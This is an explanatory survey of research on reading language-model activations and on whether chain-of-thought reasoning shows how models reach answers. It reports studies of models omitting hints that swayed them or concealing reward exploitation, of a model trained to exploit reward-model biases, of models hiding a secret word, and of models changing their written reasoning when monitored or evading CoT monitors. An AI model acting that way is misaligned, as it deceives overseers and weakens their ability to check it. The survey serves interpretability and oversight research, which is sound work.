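In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for describing a whole activation at once, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Here, the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English.

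Their system has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, and the software inserts the activation itself into the prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and calculates a list of numbers that should be as close as possible to the original activation.

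Plain copies of the target can't do this. The target has never received an activation from one of its own middle layers in place of a word, so its copy writes nonsense. The team therefore gave both parts some initial training. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would most need at that point to predict the next token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the target's activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. The team admits that this steers the verbalizer's descriptions, since it begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model would be processing.

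The main training repeats four steps:

1. The target reads a passage, and the software copies its activation for one token.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of that activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into numbers, and the description scores higher the closer those numbers are to the original.
4. The training program makes high-scoring descriptions more likely in future and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

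A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared reconstruction error}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (6, 2) and (2, 6), whose mean is (4, 4). Each lies at a squared distance of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ from the mean. If the reconstructor returns (5, 3) and (3, 5), each squared error is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and the FVE is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always returned the mean would score 0.

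The formula squares the errors, so 0.75 makes the reconstructions sound more accurate than they are. Each one in the example is only halfway between the mean and the right answer.

The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. At those values, the typical error is still about 45 to 63% of the error from always predicting the mean.

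### Why a good score doesn't require true text

In the toy example, the verbalizer only has to write something that lets the reconstructor distinguish (6, 2) from (2, 6). "Rabbit" and "mouse" would work, but so would "teapot" and "Tuesday", as long as both parts used them consistently. The score doesn't depend on whether the text is true or readable to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

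Šekrst and Geld base their criticism on this point, arguing that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does, much as a licence plate identifies a car but doesn't describe its engine. Chalnev independently built a similar system, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers did better than the descriptions at sorting the same activations.

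The Anthropic team checked whether its verbalizers had developed a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the snippets, or translating them into French, then giving the altered text to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly. It should have fallen sharply after translation if the verbalizer and reconstructor had relied on peculiar English word choices, so this is good evidence against a code in the wording. The test doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, because the reconstructor can use a false claim just as well in French.

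In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims instead, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5, an open model, and changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed many things the activations were known to contain. Paraphrasing did little harm here too, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to reflect the gist of a description far more than its details.

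In a separate toy setting, where Dingeto knew exactly what every activation contained, all five runs of standard training produced a private code. The reconstructor learned to rely on false statements, as if a description always mentioned a red hat when a story took place at night. Most of that reliance disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor, while true claims remained useful. This is a single-author preprint, and nobody has found such codes in the large autoencoders, but replacing the reconstructor is a sensible check.

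More training doesn't necessarily help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds. The descriptions became more informative on every test over the first 100 rounds. After that, they became less useful for working out how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

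### What the descriptions get right

Anthropic announced the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but the paper advises reading the descriptions for their themes and not trusting individual claims. The main reason is that the verbalizers confabulate, meaning they produce fluent claims that nothing in the activation or the input supports. They made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

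The verbalizer's broad claims were true more often than its specific ones. When the target processed a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer's description had the right subject but included a false claim that the passage named a particular source. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim.

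The claims so far are about the input, so a reader can check them. To test a claim about what the model was doing, the researchers returned to an earlier finding that Claude plans its rhymes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break.

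When the steering was strong enough, the rabbits disappeared and Claude usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. The experiment connects the description to something that influences the model, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may only have made that word more likely.

The team tried to rule this out with another edit. The user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld still offer a weaker reading, that the difference carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized.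 In that case, the result wouldn't show that the original description had correctly reported a belief.

The best evidence that the descriptions are useful is a case where the researchers could check the cause. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

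The content of a description also depends on which layer the tool reads. The team examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. Haiku had learned about these biases from fictional documents about an Oxford study. Descriptions from an autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models and sometimes the study. Those from an autoencoder that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who had only the later layer's descriptions could easily have missed the connection between the biases and reward models.

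### Whether a description adds anything to the text

A verbalizer's description of a model's activations can be true without telling a researcher anything new. If the model has just read a passage about Korean kings, the researcher can learn that the subject is Korean history by reading the same passage. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers provide privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

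They tested two methods older than the natural language autoencoder. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model, the verbalizer, while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets it continue the text. Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, inserts the activations for all the tokens at one layer into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them.

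In a common test of these methods, the target reads text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues compared the verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question but no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact, where 1 would mean that every answer was right:

| Method | What it received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
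|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | All the activations at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT must have used the activations, because it had no other access to the text. But it could have used them to work out that the text mentioned the United States and then supplied "dollar" from what it had learned in training. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by training another model to recover the input text from the activations, then having an ordinary model answer from the recovered text. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact and did somewhat worse on the two about athletes.

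To separate what the target had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, drinks and games, and trained only the target on them. When the details matched what one might guess from a person's name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%, and the answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With completely made-up names and details, both verbalizers scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

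They also did the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should not have been able to report these facts, yet LIT named the right favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses, but 45% seems too high for guessing alone.

The scores of zero are weaker evidence. A model might retrieve a person's favourite drink only when a question requires it, and then the activations for the name wouldn't contain the answer. In a related test, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the activations, and it got only 18 to 38% of the answers right, so the activations may not have contained much for a verbalizer to read. The shuffled and reversed tests don't have this problem, because in those tests verbalizers gave answers that the target hadn't learned.

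### How far the result carries over

Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, which differ in ways that should help. Their verbalizer isn't given a question that could prompt a guess, and training rewards it only for text that helps rebuild the activation. But it is still a language model with its own knowledge, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They also say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests. Those tests therefore can't show that the descriptions contain privileged information.

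The Oxford study illustrates the difficulty. The team trained the autoencoder on general text that never mentioned the study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had learned about it. The verbalizer may therefore have drawn the study from the activation or from its own weights. It didn't mention reward models at the later layer, where it could also have drawn on its weights, and this is some evidence that it used the activation. Either source would be enough for an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned.

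Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing for privileged information. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate with descriptions of a few of its activations than with the text. So the descriptions revealed information that the model couldn't report when asked. That information was still in the text, though, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, found more of it by reading.

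The descriptions seem least helpful for identifying causes. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design improved the results after the first 100 rounds. They cite other work in which several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use the descriptions as explanations, because an explanation has to identify causes.

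### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues, another team at Anthropic, asked which parts of an activation the model itself tends to put into words. Anthropic published a public summary, *A global workspace in language models*, alongside the paper.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, doesn't use a second language model. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

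$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The researchers average it over tokens and a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one context. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that such an activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

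When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. While it counted, the lens listed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in activation space. The J-space is the set of patterns that combine a small number of these directions. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The tool's word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they become predictions of the next word.

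These findings suggest that some of a model's more deliberate reasoning takes a form close to words, and that much of its other processing doesn't. But "verbalizable" here refers to what the model tends to output as words. A model might track the number of characters in a line without any tendency to output it, and a researcher could still describe that tracking in plain English. The size of the region outside the J-space therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's processing is beyond human language.

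The lens has fewer opportunities to add false details than a verbalizer, but its output contains much less information. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The output is also a list of words without grammar, so Chalmers's worry about "kill" and "humans" applies to it.

### Attempts to reduce confabulation

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao et al., September 2026) proposes a method meant to make verbalizers invent less. One model rebuilds the original text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a reader can see what information was available for the answer. The researchers generated eight versions of each text, scored them for the gist, the details, and the names and numbers, and trained the first model to prefer the better versions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the overall question-answering score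 rose from 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method.

A further test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Three earlier verbalizers invented a patient's name in 87 to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the new method. The new method mostly left names out, and it gave the correct one in only 3% of cases. Its rate of invented names was lower before the preference training, at 6%, which suggests that the improvement came from rebuilding the text first. It got the patient's sex right only 70% of the time, no better than a model given no information about the patient, while the earlier verbalizers were almost always right.

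An omission is usually safer than an invented name, particularly in medicine. But the comparison didn't include natural language autoencoders, and this tool's training rewards only fidelity to the input text. By Li and colleagues' standard, even a perfect version could reveal nothing about the model beyond that text.

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy on natural language autoencoders. During a short final stage of training, they used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward from the start of training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

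### How to tell the model from its translator

Several controls can help to show where a description comes from.

| Control | Result if the content comes from the target | Result if the translator supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the translator the input text but no activation | It does worse | It does as well |
| Keep the text the same but change the activation | The description changes to match | The description stays the same |
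| Ask about facts that only the target has learned | The answers are right | The answers are wrong or stereotyped |
| Ask about facts that only the translator has learned | The translator can't answer | The answers are right |

Researchers have begun to use the control that changes the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes it in a set of tests for activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. The oracle receives activations for exactly the same tokens after different earlier passages, and researchers check whether its answers differ meaningfully. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check for a tool that ranks phrases, in which the phrases stay the same and only the activation changes.

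Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared two versions of a model, one of which had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted one version's activations from the other's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the secret-keeping models, the description revealed the word. If the verbalizer hasn't learned the secret in training, this is some of the best evidence that an autoencoder can describe what is in a model and not just what is in the text.

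For the controls that depend on knowledge, Li and colleagues suggest training the target on new facts or choosing a verbalizer whose training ended before the target's. Researchers could also collect questions that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, the answer probably came from the activations.

These tests work best when the translator and the target are different models, but such pairings used to work poorly. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, LIT's score on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) has since made such pairings work by training an adapter, a small network that converts one model's activations into a form another model can read. Its experiments indicate that the adapter supplies most of the facts specific to the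 input, while training the translator mainly improves how it handles the task.

Asking the target model directly is also a useful check. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described a film and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were among the errors. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly can help too. Galke Poech (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* that oracles were right on 17 to 65% of samples, and that agreement among 20 answers was the best guide to how far to trust a free-text answer. But an oracle that relies on its own memory may give the same wrong answer 20 times.

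Controls are hardest to design for claims about what a model believes. Anthropic uses its autoencoders to find out whether Claude believes it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions suggested that Claude believed this. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the rate would also fall if the activations only represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark.

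The false alarms give that reply some support. The researchers flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than a belief that Claude was being tested. Researchers could investigate this with exam-style questions from someone with a clear practical reason to ask, such as a teacher checking next week's paper. If the descriptions mentioned a test of Claude as often for these questions as for a benchmark, they would probably be reflecting the format.

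## Whether a model's written reasoning says how it reached its answer

Verbalizers need so many controls partly because a second model writes the descriptions. In written reasoning, the model under study writes the steps itself, before it answers. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1, these steps could have helped produce the answer. Researchers still have to check whether they did, because a model can write sensible steps and get its answer some other way.

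### Why a model might have to write its steps down

One reason to take a model's written reasoning seriously is that information only moves up through the model's layers within a single run. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. Even if the model completes a step at every layer, it can complete only 60 steps in one run. To continue, it has to get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and an ordinary language model can only do this by writing a token and reading it as input to the next run.

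On hard enough problems, a model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity for safety in systems that "think" in human language, since people can read the text for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed.

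Even if the argument from layers is correct, much of a model's reasoning can be hidden from the reader. Many problems take far fewer than 60 steps in a row, and the model doesn't need to write any of those steps down. On longer problems, the model uses 60 layers of computation to choose each token, and a reader sees only the token. The written steps also only have to be usable by the model, so a person may not be able to follow them.

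Training doesn't require a model's written reasoning to show how it reached its answer. Many models learn to write long reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and the training program makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The score usually depends on the answer. *Beyond Semantics* points out that when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, the training treated wrong steps that happened to end in a right answer the same as correct steps.

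Developers could score the steps as well, but a model that loses points for suspicious sentences may learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has admitted doing so by accident with several models. It found no clear evidence that this made the models' reasoning less revealing, though it expects that enough pressure of this kind would. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written by an outside reviewer, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have raised.

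### Planting hints in questions

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used planted hints to test whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If a model switched to that option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

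In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, some released as late as early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The five hints that added text to the question produced 10,276 switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning for each switch presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

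The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate. Young also scored the same cases by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and sending only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
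|---|---|---|
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The row about the professor shows how much the results depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. The models mentioned the professor in nearly every trace (a piece of written reasoning), but the judge accepted only about half of these traces as acknowledgements. Many of the others probably note the professor's view, work through the question, and reach the same option as if independently. A reader of such a trace would learn that the model had noticed the hint, but would still misunderstand why it chose its answer.

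Some of the low figures may be partly noise. The sixth hint, which only moved the suggested option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. Every hint had the same number of runs, so 186 is a rough ceiling on how many switches happen by chance. The hint about an earlier conversation produced 650 switches. If 186 of those happened by chance, the model had no influence to report in 29% of the cases, and the 35.5% figure understates how faithful it was.

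The wording of the hints matters too. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results establish that reasoning models, including recent ones, often leave out something that changed their answer, but none of the percentages measures a model's general level of honesty.

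### Training on steps from the wrong problem

A hint test checks for one omission in a model's written reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* reports an experiment on the broader question of whether the steps have to make sense for a model to benefit from writing them.

The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every step of the reasoning, which is nearly impossible when the reasoning is in free-form English. The training examples came from A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one that seems to lie on the shortest path. Each example contained a maze, a record of the squares A* considered, and the correct path.

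One model learned from 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, the steps for solving it, and the path. It then solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. A model that learned from only mazes and paths solved 10.0%. For a third model, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the steps for a different maze. This model solved 83.3%, even though the steps it wrote were never valid for the maze it was solving.

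On a second type of maze, with open, cave-like spaces, the model with shuffled steps scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for the model with correct steps. Shuffling a small share of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share grew. The researchers suspect that models benefit when the steps are of a consistent kind, whether or not they are correct.

They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. The model that had learned correct steps for the cave-like mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the other type of maze, that share stayed above 97%.

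Trace length was also a poor guide to how hard a problem was. On familiar mazes, models wrote more when A* would have needed more steps, but on unfamiliar mazes there was almost no correlation (0.02).

These results refute the idea that written steps can help only if they are correct steps for the problem. They fit Wang's distinction between the meaning of the text and the extra computation a model gets by writing it. They don't show that a large language model's steps have no effect on its answers. The model trained on shuffled traces had no chance to learn from relevant steps, whereas a model trained on human explanations did. The checking program was also strict, since a single error invalidated a whole trace. A follow-up with Qwen3 8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, gave largely similar results, but it too used mazes.

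### When the language drifts

If training rewards only the answer, nothing keeps the written reasoning in standard English. DeepSeek's R1 mixed English with Chinese, which a bilingual reader could follow. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that works with OpenAI, has found written reasoning that is harder to read.

Bronson Schoen, whose job at Apollo includes reading the raw reasoning of advanced models, described that reasoning on a podcast in 2026. This account is second-hand, taken from Techno 之王's (2026) retelling of the conversation in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"). As training went on, some words, including "vantage", "disclaim", "illusions" and "craft", became far more frequent than in ordinary English. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time. The rest of the time, nobody could be sure what they meant.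 In one case, "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a maths problem with nothing before or after to explain it, and the model carried on with the maths.

There are at least three explanations for a phrase like this. It may be a neologism, used consistently with a meaning that no existing English word or phrase has. It may be shorthand for something that could be written out as a longer English sentence. Or it may be meaningless filler that gives the model a few more runs before it has to answer.

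Schoen favours shorthand as the explanation, comparing the traces to notes that people type into their phones for their own use. He says that models have plenty of spare room in which such habits can develop. "Craft" fits this explanation well. Models write things like "let's craft message to final", and Schoen takes the word to mark the move from working on a problem to composing the answer. "Illusions" is harder to explain as shorthand, and spare room would encourage filler just as much. The maze experiment also makes filler more believable, since those models did well with steps unrelated to their mazes.

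Editing a model's reasoning traces might show whether they reflect how it reached its answer, though reading more of them probably won't. A researcher could change an odd phrase in a trace, let the model continue from there, and compare the answers over many runs.

| Edit | If the phrase has a private meaning | If it is shorthand | If it is filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap it for a different odd phrase | Answers change | Answers change | Little effect |
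| Replace it with a plain English version | Answers change, because the English misses something | Little effect | Little effect |
| Delete it | Answers get worse | Answers get worse | Little effect, apart from the lost runs |

The edits would have to be made where the phrase could matter, because a step that the model never uses again will look like filler whatever it means. The explanation may also differ from word to word.

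A hidden code in normal-looking prose would be a separate problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has seen no evidence of one in Astra, the model it released in September 2026. That finding is of little help with "disclaimer illusions", which doesn't look like normal prose.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some designs let a model work through many steps without writing anything. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In one, the model still proceeds position by position, as it does when it writes, but uses lists of numbers instead of words. The other, called recurrent depth, passes an activation through the same group of layers several times before the model picks its next token.

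Recurrent depth removes the limit that made writing necessary. Suppose that 20 of the 60 layers form a loop and the model goes round it ten times. Each token then gets

$$40 + 10 \times 20 = 240$$

layers' worth of computation, and the problem with 200 steps can fit inside a single run.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built such a model with 3.5 billion adjustable numbers. Extra rounds improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation that a model with 50 billion adjustable numbers would use. They say that the design can capture kinds of reasoning that are "not easily represented in words", which is a much weaker claim than saying that words can't express them. The better scores don't establish even this weaker claim, because the model may use its extra rounds for steps that could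 easily be put into words.

Looping has drawbacks that may slow its spread. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each round adds to the waiting time and that memory use normally grows with the number of rounds, which makes many rounds impractical on small devices. But developers don't have to train a looped model from scratch. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes how to convert an existing model by removing some of its layers, looping others, and training it a little more to repair the damage.

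### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, recurrent depth became a public controversy. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra and would also make less of its thinking visible. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which passes on a TechCrunch article about that report, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and says that Astra's use of it is reportedly limited. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the looping until people could learn nothing from written reasoning.

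OpenAI confirms in its system card that people can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is less clear. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI denies that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer and says that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, but that this was unintentional. The denial is hard to interpret because every language model does most of its computation in layers that no user sees. It might mean that Astra has no loop, or that it has one that doesn't replace written reasoning.

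Others have reported that OpenAI deliberately limited what people can see of the model's output to improve its abilities. TNW (2026) noted on 5 September that the company hadn't confirmed this, and quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complaining of "confused reporting". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, treats it as fact that Astra uses recurrent depth and says OpenAI denies that this caused the decline. But in December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by another LessWrong author, draganover (2026), still said only that Astra was "reportedly" a looped model. It seems best to treat the decline as established, the loop as probable, and the connection between them as unproven.

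### Why newer models may write less of their reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks at two abilities that, like looping, could make written reasoning less revealing. They are how well a model solves problems without writing any steps and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like.

The first ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

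$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. Developers spend enormous sums to lower perplexity, so if OpenAI is right, models will become harder to monitor as a side effect of improving. draganover collects further evidence for the link. The link is a correlation, and larger models may simply do better on both counts, but the trend would still be a problem for people who rely on reading the text.

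The second ability can grow with reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote. Models can also change what they write when they know someone is monitoring it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports this about Astra.

Neither ability shows that a given trace is misleading, and OpenAI calls both of them imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its real steps. Inc. Russia, reporting on the study, adds that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading monitors. It also says that a fairly small model that writes a lot can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to check, but the extra writing takes more time and money.

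Training might reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a last stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information:

$$I(R; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the output $A$, and $H(A \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning $R$. If four answers are equally likely and the reasoning shows which one the model will give, the uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 0. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less revealing, and all three improved. This could be very useful for predicting what a model is about to do, but it is less useful for learning how the model got there, because a trace containing only "the answer is B" would remove the same 2 bits as an accurate list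 of steps.

### The summary that users see

Many users never see the written reasoning, only a summary of it. The model's text is a translation of its computation, and the summary translates that text again into something shorter and more presentable. A mistake in either translation will reach the user.

Some evidence suggests that summaries make the reasoning sound nicer than it was. According to Techno 之王, the paper "Stolen Thoughts" compares raw reasoning obtained from several advanced models with the official summaries. In one example, a complaint that the task was annoying became a remark about how challenging and exciting it was. This example is second-hand, but it shows that a user couldn't detect a change of tone, though they might notice a wrong sum in a summary.

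Answers also often omit a hint that the reasoning mentions, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not find out about it. Young used a word search to compare the two and found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the admission. That may be too strong, because an answer to a science question normally explains the science and leaves out how the writer came to believe it.

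### What would show that a trace carried the work

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24, and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the total is 408. These steps are correct, but the model may have found 408 another way. To test this, a researcher could change 68 to 78 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 418, the model was using the written number. If the answer stays at 408 and the model writes nothing about a mistake, it probably didn't get its answer from the written step.

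One edit isn't enough, because a capable model may quietly correct an error that it notices. It helps to combine several tests:

- Ask for the answer with no written steps. If the model does just as well, it didn't need the trace.
- Cut the trace off early. If the answer is already fixed after the first line, the later lines came too late to matter.
- Replace the steps with the same amount of meaningless text. If accuracy holds up, the model needed the extra runs and not the content.
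- Reword the steps without changing what they say. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something other than their ordinary meaning.

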